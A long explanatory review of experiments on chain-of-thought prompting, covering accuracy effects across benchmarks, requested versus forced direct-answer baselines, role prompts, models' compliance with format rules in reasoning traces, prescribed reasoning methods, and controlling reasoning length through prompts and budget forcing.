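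Kojima and colleagues tested the instruction on 12 datasets, and the effect varied. It raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names. On the three-object version of the shuffling problem, accuracy rose from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%. But on AddSub, a set of easy arithmetic problems that don't need a chain of calculations, it fell from 72.2% to 69.6%.

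In their 2024 meta-analysis, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult logic and language tasks. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.5 points more on the symbolic tasks than on the language tasks, and the difference grew when they prevented the models from reasoning in their direct answers. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points. These results roughly fit the theory, since joining letters and tracking objects are serial tasks, while many language questions depend on whether the model knows or can find a fact.

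Telling a model to reason in steps can also lower its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues found that many of its written arguments were still sound, and that in some cases the model reached several acceptable options and failed to narrow them to one. The test is partly at fault in those cases, since a person might also find more than one option defensible.

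A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, included in Ariel and colleagues' survey of published claims, tested models on artificial grammars. The solver sees strings of letters that follow a hidden rule and judges whether new strings follow it too. Chain of thought lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger for strong models than for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One possible reason is that familiarity with many examples can support a good judgement even when nobody can state the rule, so relying on a written rule may be less accurate than relying on that familiarity.

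The early finding that reasoning in steps makes small models less accurate has not held up well. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. Reasoning in steps lowered the smallest model's accuracy in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and the type of direct answer used for comparison. Size probably mattered in 2022 because only the largest models had learned to write usable steps, which models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can now do.

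### Smaller average gains and less consistent answers

By 2025, telling a model to reason step by step was standard advice. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was still worth following. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to "Think step by step," another told it to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and a third added nothing to the question.

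Five of the models were ordinary chatbots. Their average accuracy was higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct prompt. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Responses took 35% to 600% longer, an increase of about 5 to 15 seconds.

The results were different when Meincke and colleagues counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% on this measure and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three got worse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. Average accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions because a single error spoils a perfect record. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, so that it averages 50% and has one perfect record. If with written steps it gets the first question right 24 times out of 25 and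 the second 15 times, its average rises to 78% but it has no perfect records. Even a question that a model gets right 97% of the time has only a 47% chance of 25 correct answers in a row. The step-by-step prompt may therefore suit someone who can ask several times and take the most common answer better than someone who needs the same correct answer every time.

The other three were reasoning models. The instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. Because these models already reasoned by default, the small gains are evidence about the effect of the instruction, not about the value of reasoning.

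The ordinary chatbots had a milder form of the same problem, because most of them wrote a short chain of thought even when the prompt added nothing to the question. Meincke and colleagues therefore advise against asking for an answer without explanation, which can lower accuracy by suppressing steps the model would otherwise have written. The third condition, in which the prompt added nothing, also dropped a rule about how to format the answer, so the missing instruction was not its only difference from the others.

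### When worked examples get in the way

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on GSM8K with and without prompts. It tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which was trained specifically for mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model with strong results in mathematics; and Llama 3.1, a general model without special training in reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent. The row for human-written examples gives the best result from any number of examples, with or without format instructions.

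| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written worked examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |

The method that had produced the large gains of 2022 lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that the examples distracted the model, because it had to imitate an unfamiliar style and format as well as solve the problem. With examples that Mathstral had written itself, its accuracy was at most 85.5%, close to its best result without examples. The drop was therefore apparently due to the style of the human solutions rather than the presence of examples.

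Llama still gained 14 points from the single sentence, and one of its failures suggests why. The problem was to find how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill, and the correct answer is 15 litres. Given the question alone, Llama answered "16 liters" before calculating. Its calculation reached 15, but it made further errors and returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the problem before answering and got 15. Llama's steps came too late because they followed its answer, as in the variant by Wei and colleagues. Pushkin and colleagues, like Kojima, placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response, so Llama could no longer open with a number. Some of its gain may therefore come from this prefilling, and simply asking Llama to reason in steps might have helped less.

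The experiment covers one dataset and three models that are small by current standards. The scoring method can also greatly affect the results. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the format of the example, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer separately.

### Requested and forced direct answers

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons that had measured a gain over direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They call accuracy under these conditions the *requested baseline*. To measure a *forced baseline*, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and let it generate at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for steps.

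The researchers tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, all with weights that anyone can download. The main benchmarks were GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Each model answered every question with "Let's think step by step" and under both baselines. Since small changes in wording can affect accuracy, the researchers repeated every test with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results. They turned off any built-in reasoning modes.

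The models often wrote more than the final answer when asked for it alone. On average, they wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the GSM8K questions, 43% of the MATH-500 questions and 32% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. The models still answered at length a third of the time when told not to show any working under any circumstances. When the prompt did not mention working, they answered at length on almost every GSM8K question.

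Only some of the long answers contained reasoning. Another language model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for at least one step not already stated in the question. It found one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short answers. Most of the remaining long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. On MATH-500, long answers to prompts requesting a direct answer were correct 38.0% of the time. Accuracy on the same questions was 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% with chain of thought, so these supposedly direct answers were closer in accuracy to chain of thought, the condition they were meant to contrast with.

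A short calculation predicts how much this shrinks the measured gain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy when forced, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, requested accuracy is

R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

and the gain over the requested baseline is

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

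Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics benchmarks. With its reasoning mode off, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 16.0 points higher with chain of thought than with forced answers. When asked for only the answer, it still gave a long answer 79% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or 3.4 points, over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). A comparison with requested answers alone would have suggested that reasoning in steps barely improves this model's accuracy.

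The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between models. On GSM8K, when the scoring accepted correct answers in any format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 38.8 points over its requested answers and Mistral Large 3 gained 40.4. Over forced answers, Llama gained 60.6 points and Mistral gained 40.6. Llama had given long answers to 41% of the requests, and Mistral to almost none. Among the 29 smaller models, changing the baseline reversed the order of about one pair in five, while two random templates with the same baseline agreed on the order of 92% to 96% of pairs.

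Some earlier claims about which models benefit may therefore reflect the choice of baseline. On MATH-500, under the requested baseline, gains rose by only 0.03 points for each point of model accuracy, compared with 1.07 points under the forced baseline. Strong models appeared to gain little more than weak ones under the requested baseline because the strong models' direct answers already included much of the benefit of reasoning in steps.

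Wei and colleagues' baseline, which used examples with answers only, may have been less affected by this. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before a GSM8K question, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to write and raised it by 2.9 points when they were not. So a prompt with no instruction about reasoning can stop a model from reasoning, and a researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the examples had confused the models.

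The forced baseline also has faults, because starting an answer for a model can change what it would have said. One Qwen model rarely showed any working on MATH-500, yet it was right 36.2% of the time when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. This gap appeared even though they also accepted answers in the wrong format. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, where long answers were often just long names. Neither baseline isolates reasoning perfectly or can detect computation that the network does without writing anything.

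A small gain from the instruction therefore often means that the model already reasons in steps without it. If a model always answers at length, even when the prompt does not mention working, w is 1 and the formula predicts no gain. Pushkin and colleagues found gains close to this for Mathstral and Qwen, about two points each. Yu and colleagues found no gain in their AIME experiment, which matches the prediction.

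Writing out the steps still improves accuracy. The median open-weight model scored 50 points higher on GSM8K and 31 points higher on MATH-500 with written steps than when it was asked to answer directly. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, solved 57% of the MATH-500 problems when forced to answer at once and 97% with steps. An instruction to reason in steps that seems useless when added to a question can still matter a great deal if another part of the prompt would otherwise keep the model from writing them. The leading developers' flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so their measured gains depend even more on how the researcher obtained the direct answers.

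Ariel and colleagues also compared the instruction with the built-in reasoning modes of eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family. With the mode off and the instruction on, average accuracy was 95.5% on GSM8K and 90.2% on MATH-500. With the mode on, it was 84.6% and 85.5%. Most of the gap came from models that often hit the output length limit, which counted as a wrong answer. In this mode, the other models came close to their prompted results on GSM8K and exceeded them on MATH-500. On problems of this difficulty, the instruction therefore worked about as well as a mode that developers had trained for reasoning. However, the instruction relied on the same trained weights, and the comparison may not hold for harder problems that need longer reasoning.

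### Large gains from assigned roles

Some researchers have tried to improve the step-by-step instruction by giving the model a role. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told models, for instance, that they were an expert mathematician and should use that expertise to think step by step. They tested 20 non-reasoning models on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points.

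The 44-point gain came from Google's Gemma 3 12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each, where guessing would score 20%. The model scored 20.9% with the question alone, 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3% with the best role. With the same two baseline prompts, Gemma solved more than 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it could probably do better than guess at algebra. It is more likely that the scoring program misread its answers. The program picked the first text that fitted the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and a role prompt may have led the model to state its choice in a form that the program read correctly. Khan and colleagues also ran a test on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, and specified the answer format in every prompt. In that test, Gemma scored 86.1% on algebra with the question alone and 86.6% with a role.

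Other scores also suggest problems with format. Gemma 2 9B, in the role of a poet, got 3.9% on AQuA-RAT. Bad reasoning alone should not push the score below about 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

In the main results, role prompts also had more attempts than the baselines. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and placement, chosen on the same questions used for the final score. For an open-weight model, they usually compared the best of six role prompts (two roles in three placements) with the better of two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, a role prompt would come first by chance 75% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that roles beat both baselines in about two thirds of all cases, which is no better than chance would produce.

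Their full results for GPT-4.1-nano on AQuA-RAT show what this selection can leave out. The model scored 76.0% when given the question alone. Of 24 role prompts, only one did better, at 78.0%, a difference of five questions out of 254. That prompt cast the model as a physician, and accuracy fell to 52.4% when the same phrase came after the question instead of before it. The 24 role prompts averaged 66.9%, nine points below the question alone.

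The evidence for roles is better for GPT-4o-mini on the same problems. Of the 24 role prompts, 20 beat both baselines, and their average was 73.4%, compared with 69.3% for the better baseline. Selection can't explain that, although easier scoring might. But all three mathematician prompts scored below the better baseline, while the literacy specialist was among the best roles for algebra, at 78% to 79%. The role prompts therefore probably didn't change the model's use of mathematical expertise.

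## Experiments that tell a model what form its reasoning should take

Most of the accuracy experiments tested whether writing steps improves a model's answers, but a prompt can also specify what form the steps should take, such as writing them in Spanish or testing one assumption at a time. Researchers usually report a compliance rate, which is the share of outputs that pass a fixed check, whether or not the answer is right. Reasoning models have often ignored rules about the format of their reasoning traces, even when they could follow the same rules in their answers. Prompts that prescribe how to solve a problem have changed the written reasoning more, but have not often made the answers more accurate.

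### Six rules for the reasoning trace

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with six kinds of instruction. The model had to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end its reasoning with a set disclaimer, put the reasoning in JSON (a data format that programs can read), write it all in capitals, or use no commas. They tested six open-weight reasoning models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters and used software to check every output.

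They ran each question twice, once with the rule applied to the reasoning trace and once with it applied to the answer, where the model had to write out its reasoning again. The models obeyed the rule 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% of the time in the trace. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate in the answer, 78.7%, but only 25.0% in the trace. Since the questions and rules were the same, the low rate in the trace can't be due simply to models not understanding the rules.

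Compliance also varied greatly between rules. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, but all six models scored zero on reasoning in JSON or in capitals. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 75% of its answers in JSON, so the format was not too hard for it.

Part of the 15.6% is probably luck. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 named English, which a model might well have used anyway. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would meet them without any instruction. A model that always reasoned in English and ignored every rule could therefore score about 8%, compared with the 11% that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored.

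Compliance hardly changed when the researchers gave three models a prompt that named the markers around the reasoning trace. The results therefore probably don't depend on whether the prompt makes clear which part of the output counts as reasoning.

Models tended to comply less in their traces on harder questions. For each model, Kwon and colleagues correlated accuracy with compliance across the five question collections. All six correlations were positive, with an average of 0.784. Harder questions also lead to longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation from 0.863 to 0.335 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.387 to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1, though it remained positive for all six models. Each correlation rests on only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only two of the six did before the adjustment.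 The results are therefore weak evidence for a link with difficulty, though the link is plausible.

When a trace broke its rule, the researchers told the model so, showed it the trace and had it answer again. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. The increase overstates how much the second attempt helped. Only failed traces got a second attempt, so the rate could not fall. The improvement was also largest for the word limit, where the second trace was often short because the model was responding to the conversation instead of working through the problem again. Fine-tuning one of the models on compliant traces also raised its compliance.

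### How the first word gets in the way

In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran an even simpler test, specifying only the first sentence. They told reasoning models to begin their reasoning with "I am a large language model." On 198 science questions, only two models complied more than half the time, and only slightly more. Some of the others wrote the sentence in the wrong place. Phi-4-reasoning-plus included it in about 90% of its outputs, but usually at the end of the trace, while Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer. The models failed in similar ways when the required sentence was about checking the question, which would fit naturally into a trace.

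Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that the probability of Qwen3-32B beginning its trace with the token "Okay" is 99.89% when the prompt has no rule about form and 99.40% when it has one. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, another open model, the figures are 99.52% and 98.48%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to "Alright".

Opening with "Okay" is enough to break several of the rules, such as writing in capitals or starting with a sentence number. For four such rules, the researchers found that about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at the first token.

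They then compared the probability of a compliant first token with and without the instruction. The instruction raised this probability for every rule in both models, but the total never reached 0.25%, or one trace in 400. The prompt shifted the steps term of the formula in the right direction, but from a very low starting point. If compliant openings have a probability of 0.002%, an instruction that makes them a hundred times more likely raises that to only 0.2%, so it still fails 99.8% of the time.

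Van Deventer and colleagues changed the opening in two ways to test whether it was the obstacle. In one experiment, they prefilled the trace with the first token, or the first 64 tokens, of a compliant example and scored only what the model wrote after that. In the other, they banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token. They also combined the ban with an example of compliant reasoning in the prompt.

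The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For most rules, the score is the share of sentences or letters that comply. The first column comes from the prefilling experiment; the corresponding scores in the banning experiment differed by at most 0.07.

| Rule | Instruction alone | First token prefilled | 64 tokens prefilled | Usual openings banned | Ban plus example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
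| Write in Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Replace certain letters with digits | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Number each sentence | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Begin each sentence with a set word | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Write in capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| End each sentence with a set word | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Avoid the first person | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
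| Avoid a given word | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A single token was enough to make Qwen write almost entirely in Spanish. Other rules needed more text, but with 64 tokens Qwen scored above 0.85 on all six rules that involve adding something or changing the style. Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that the opening sets a pattern that the model continues. Text that begins in capitals makes more capitals likely, just as "Okay" makes an ordinary trace likely.

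Banning the usual openings raised the average score over all eight rules from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo. With an example instead of the ban, the averages were about 0.26 and 0.06, and with both they were 0.490 and 0.374. In both models, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. This was clearest for the rule about capitals, where Qwen scored 0.03 with an example, 0.10 with the ban and 0.78 with both, so the example apparently had little effect as long as the model could begin with "Okay".

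The ban did not always lead the model to a suitable opening. Qwen almost never numbered its sentences after the ban, even with an example, but it did so reliably when the researchers supplied the first token.

These experiments left the weights unchanged, so Qwen and OLMo already had most of the ability that their low scores seemed to rule out. Prefilling and banning got the models to use this ability when the prompt alone did not, but both methods require access to the start of the trace, which users of commercial models often lack.

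Not every model has such a fixed opening. GLM-5.2's most common opening, "The question", appeared in 77.7% of its traces without a rule about form and in only 30.0% with one. This model averaged 0.50 on the eight rules with no intervention. On the rule about capitals, which all six models in ReasonIF had failed, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82. ReasonIF was stricter, requiring every letter to be a capital, but these traces still largely follow the instruction. Newer models aren't always better at this, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.34. Such results matter to people who monitor models by reading their traces, because a trace is more informative if the model can't easily change what it writes there.

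### Why leaving something out is different

Prefilling did little for the rule against using a given word. Even after 64 compliant tokens, Qwen's score was only 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the instruction alone. One likely reason is that 64 tokens without the word "energy" look like any other text, so they give the model no pattern to continue. The model also doesn't usually fail at the first token, because "Okay" doesn't break this rule. A long prefill helped more with the rule against the first person, perhaps because an impersonal style is a pattern the model can continue.

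The scoring is also stricter for these two rules, because a single forbidden word anywhere in the trace gives a score of zero. Suppose a model writes 200 sentences and has a 99% chance of following the rule in each one. If the rule is to begin each sentence with a set word, the model scores about 0.99. If the rule is to avoid a word, and the slips are independent, the model has only a 13% chance of avoiding a zero. A model can therefore score low on these rules even when it follows them in most sentences.

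Van Deventer and colleagues also compared the scores of twelve models and found that those that did well on one of the six rules about additions or style tended to do well on the other five, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. The two rules about leaving something out had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the average correlation between the two groups was −0.29. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did so well on capitals, scored 0.00 on avoiding a word and 0.01 on avoiding the first person. The negative correlation may mean that the two kinds of rule depend on different abilities, but it may also partly reflect the length of the traces, since a model that writes more has more chances to include what it was told to leave out. Twelve models are too few to confirm either explanation.

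### Prompts that prescribe a method

The format experiments measure control over surface form, since the same argument can be written in capitals or lower case. A model that can't write its reasoning in capitals may still be able to solve a problem in a different way when told to. A model that always opens with "Okay" may also be able to change its method, because almost any argument can follow that word. To test whether a prompt can change the method, researchers have to tell the model which method to use.

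In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) told language models what form their reasoning should take on puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. In one puzzle, A says that if C is truthful, B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is truthful. One method is to make a supposition and follow its consequences. If C is truthful, then so is A. B's statement is then false and A's is true, which is consistent with the supposition. Another method is to build a chain of deductions from the statements. C's statement means that A and C are of the same type, so B's statement is false and B is a liar. That makes A's statement true, so A is truthful, and so is C.

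The researchers prescribed two other methods. In the compound method, the model repeatedly combines intermediate conclusions, and in concatenation it merges several statements into one. They tried three kinds of prompt and chose the one that seemed to work best, a definition of the method followed by a list of steps. They read 100 solutions for each prompt and model. The table shows how often the written solution used each method.

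| Method | Phi-4, none prescribed | Phi-4, this one prescribed | R1-Distill, none prescribed | R1-Distill, this one prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
| Chain | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Compound | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

Phi-4 is an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters, and R1-Distill is a reasoning model with 7 billion. The prompt made both models use every method more often, including ones they rarely used by default. This is good evidence that a prompt can change the form of the argument. But the methods were defined so broadly that any solution in which each step led logically to the next could count as a chain. A model could also have imitated the listed steps in writing without changing how it arrived at the answer.

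Reasoning models may be harder to redirect when an instruction is unusual. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that they tend to override such instructions and return to familiar patterns of reasoning, even though they are capable of following the instructions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in the models it studied, changing the first token of the reasoning trace, for instance to "Let" or "To", could also greatly change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning on the same question.

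Chen and colleagues found an indirect way to change the content of a trace with prompts. With the reasoning mode off, they had four small Qwen3 models summarise their own traces as lists of steps, add or remove particular kinds of step, and expand the lists into full traces. The models then answered from the new traces. The edits included adding checks that a method applied to the problem and removing repetition. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3% to 5.7% in three of the models and fell in the fourth, which had already lost accuracy when it summarised and expanded its traces without edits. The models could evidently follow instructions about reasoning when editing a trace, though they followed them poorly when writing one.

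### Whether a prescribed method improves the answers

The prompts that greatly changed Phi-4's method barely changed its accuracy. It solved 47.2% of the puzzles when the prompt didn't prescribe a method and between 45.1% and 49.0% when it did. R1-Distill solved 63.4% without a prescribed method and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one.

At least one of the four prescribed methods gave the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles for Phi-4 and 90.1% for R1-Distill. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy would rise sharply if a model could pick the best method for each puzzle. But both models choose tokens partly at random, so four runs with the same prompt would also have produced different answers. Four independent attempts with a 47% chance of success each would include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. Without a comparison with four runs of the same prompt, it is unclear whether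 the high figures come from the choice of method or from the repeated attempts.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested scientific planning by giving models five rounds of simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a chemical reaction. One prompt stated only general aims. The other prescribed four steps, in which the model updated its list of likely mechanisms, worked out how they differed, designed an experiment to separate them and predicted the result under each mechanism. Two language models judged the written predictions, and all nine models had higher average scores with the second prompt. The rate at which they identified the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect of a few points in either direction.

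*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger test in chemistry, with 5,000 reactions and eight attempts at each. Adding prompts to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more did not improve accuracy at any of three stages of the model's training. Accuracy changed by at most 1.03 points, mostly downward, which suggests that departing from the habits acquired in training slightly reduced it.

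The best results for prescribed methods come from competition mathematics. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted general strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases or setting up coordinates, from human and model solutions. They gave these to models as hints. Qwen3-8B solved 63.8% of their test problems without hints, 66.0% with hints from human solutions and 65.4% with hints from model solutions. When a program selected up to five hints for each problem, based on what had helped on similar problems, accuracy rose to 68.6%. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, the selected hints raised accuracy from 67.3% to 74.0%, or about two more problems solved on average.

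A strategy that was common in successful solutions did not always help as a hint. For example, setting up coordinates tended to work better when the hint came from a model's solution, while looking for similar triangles worked better when it came from a human's. Correct solutions were much more likely to apply at least one hint properly, which suggests that the models used the hints. However, a hint chosen for a particular problem also gives the model information about it, as the core ideas did in the AIME experiment by Yu and colleagues. The gains suggest that well-chosen hints help, but they don't show that one general instruction about method would help as much.

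A model can fail even with a complete and correct method if it can't carry out the steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks one at a time between three pegs. The models of the time still had trouble executing long sequences of steps consistently, although the researchers had expected following the algorithm to take much less computation than discovering a solution. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete it without a mistake in about 36% of attempts.

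## Experiments on controlling how long a model reasons

Prompts, constraints and training can be compared more directly on reasoning length than on format or method, because length can be measured by counting tokens. Someone can ask for 1,000 tokens of reasoning in a prompt, use a program to end the reasoning after 1,000 tokens, or train a model to keep to a requested length. In most experiments, a number in the prompt had little effect on how long reasoning models reasoned unless training had rewarded them for following it.

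### Asking for a length in the prompt

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the 2024 AIME problems and told it to think for around 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The prompt asked it to finish within 100 tokens of that budget and to take the budget "very seriously". The model used about 8,000 tokens on average whatever the budget, so it overran the small budgets and fell far short of the large ones. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens made responses about 20% longer, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. Accuracy did not depend on the budget.

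Two other wordings gave the same pattern, and a reference to the budget appeared in only one trace. Marjanović and colleagues find this unsurprising, because DeepSeek's training rewarded correct answers in the right format, with no reward for keeping to a requested length.

Some models respond a little more to a requested reasoning length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. A request four times as large made the reasoning 1.7 times as long.

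*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models on programming tasks, allowing up to 32,000 tokens of output. Adding a limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens to the prompt made a substantial difference to only one model, OLMo3-7B, which went over the limit on 22% of tasks instead of 36%. Another model, OpenReason-7B, went over it more often than before.

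Instructions without a number sometimes worked better. Without any added instruction, Qwen3-8B used up all 32,000 tokens before starting its answer on 21.4% of tasks. When Twist and colleagues told it not to reason step by step and to briefly consider points such as inputs, outputs and unusual cases, the rate fell to 3.6% and accuracy stayed about the same. But this prompt and a plain request for brevity each lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B by 17 to 19 percentage points, although that model had rarely run out of tokens without them. A prompt can shorten reasoning a great deal, but its effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another, even in the same family.

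### Token limits in s1

The best-known comparison of prompted and enforced limits is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. For one version of the model, each question included a limit that its trace obeyed, such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". This version was therefore better prepared than DeepSeek-R1 to follow a limit in the prompt.

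The experiments tested five limits on the length of the reasoning trace, using the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. In one set of runs the model could write without a cutoff, and in the other a program ended the trace at the limit. The table shows the average trace length in tokens and the number of problems solved.

| Limit in the prompt | Length, limit not enforced | Solved | Length, limit enforced | Solved |
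|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 8 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 9 | 2,048 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 10 | 4,031 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 10 | 5,664 | 10 |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 12 | 6,330 | 12 |

The average length stayed within the limit in two of the five settings when only the prompt set the limit, and in all five when the program enforced it. With only the prompt, the model averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens whatever the limit, so it met the two largest limits only because they were near or above its usual length. Ending traces at 16,384 tokens lowered the average from 7,500 to 6,330, so some individual traces had exceeded even those limits.

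Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the model can't reliably count tokens, so they also tried having it count steps. They trained a version that divided its trace into steps and wrote before each one how many were left. With a limit of 16 steps, it used 123 on average, sometimes counting down into negative numbers. When a program stopped it at zero, the steps became longer, averaging 96 tokens with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. Without enforcement, the model stayed within the limit in three of five settings by their measure, which allows 100 tokens per step, and in two by the number of steps.

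They also tried asking the model in general terms to think briefly or at length. On all three benchmarks, it wrote longer traces when asked to think at length than when asked to think briefly. But on the AIME, it wrote 8,033 tokens when asked to think briefly and 6,109 when the prompt did not mention length. It solved 9 problems when asked to think briefly, 11 when asked to think at length and 15 with neither request. Accuracy was also lower with either request on the other two benchmarks. The added sentences may have disturbed a model that had learned to reason from just 1,000 examples.

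### Forcing the reasoning to end or continue

Muennighoff and colleagues call their method of enforcing reasoning length *budget forcing*. A program ends the reasoning by inserting the marker that closes the trace, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To extend the reasoning, the program blocks that marker and can add "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

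Budget forcing ends the reasoning trace but leaves room for an answer, though that answer may be based on unfinished reasoning. A limit on the whole output can cut the model off before it answers. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens with its reasoning mode on, the model used all of them on the trace, never started an answer and scored 8.4%.

In s1, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the limit. Ending the traces at 1,024 tokens reduced the number of solved problems from eight to one. At 2,048 tokens, the model still solved nine, using less than a third of the tokens it used without enforcement. Thirty problems are too few to show that the shorter reasoning was equally good, but much of the longer trace apparently added little.

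Limiting the trace also doesn't necessarily limit the reasoning. When the program stopped the model after 16 steps, its traces averaged 1,517 tokens, but its answers grew from 665 tokens to 1,111. Some of the reasoning had probably moved from the trace to the answer.

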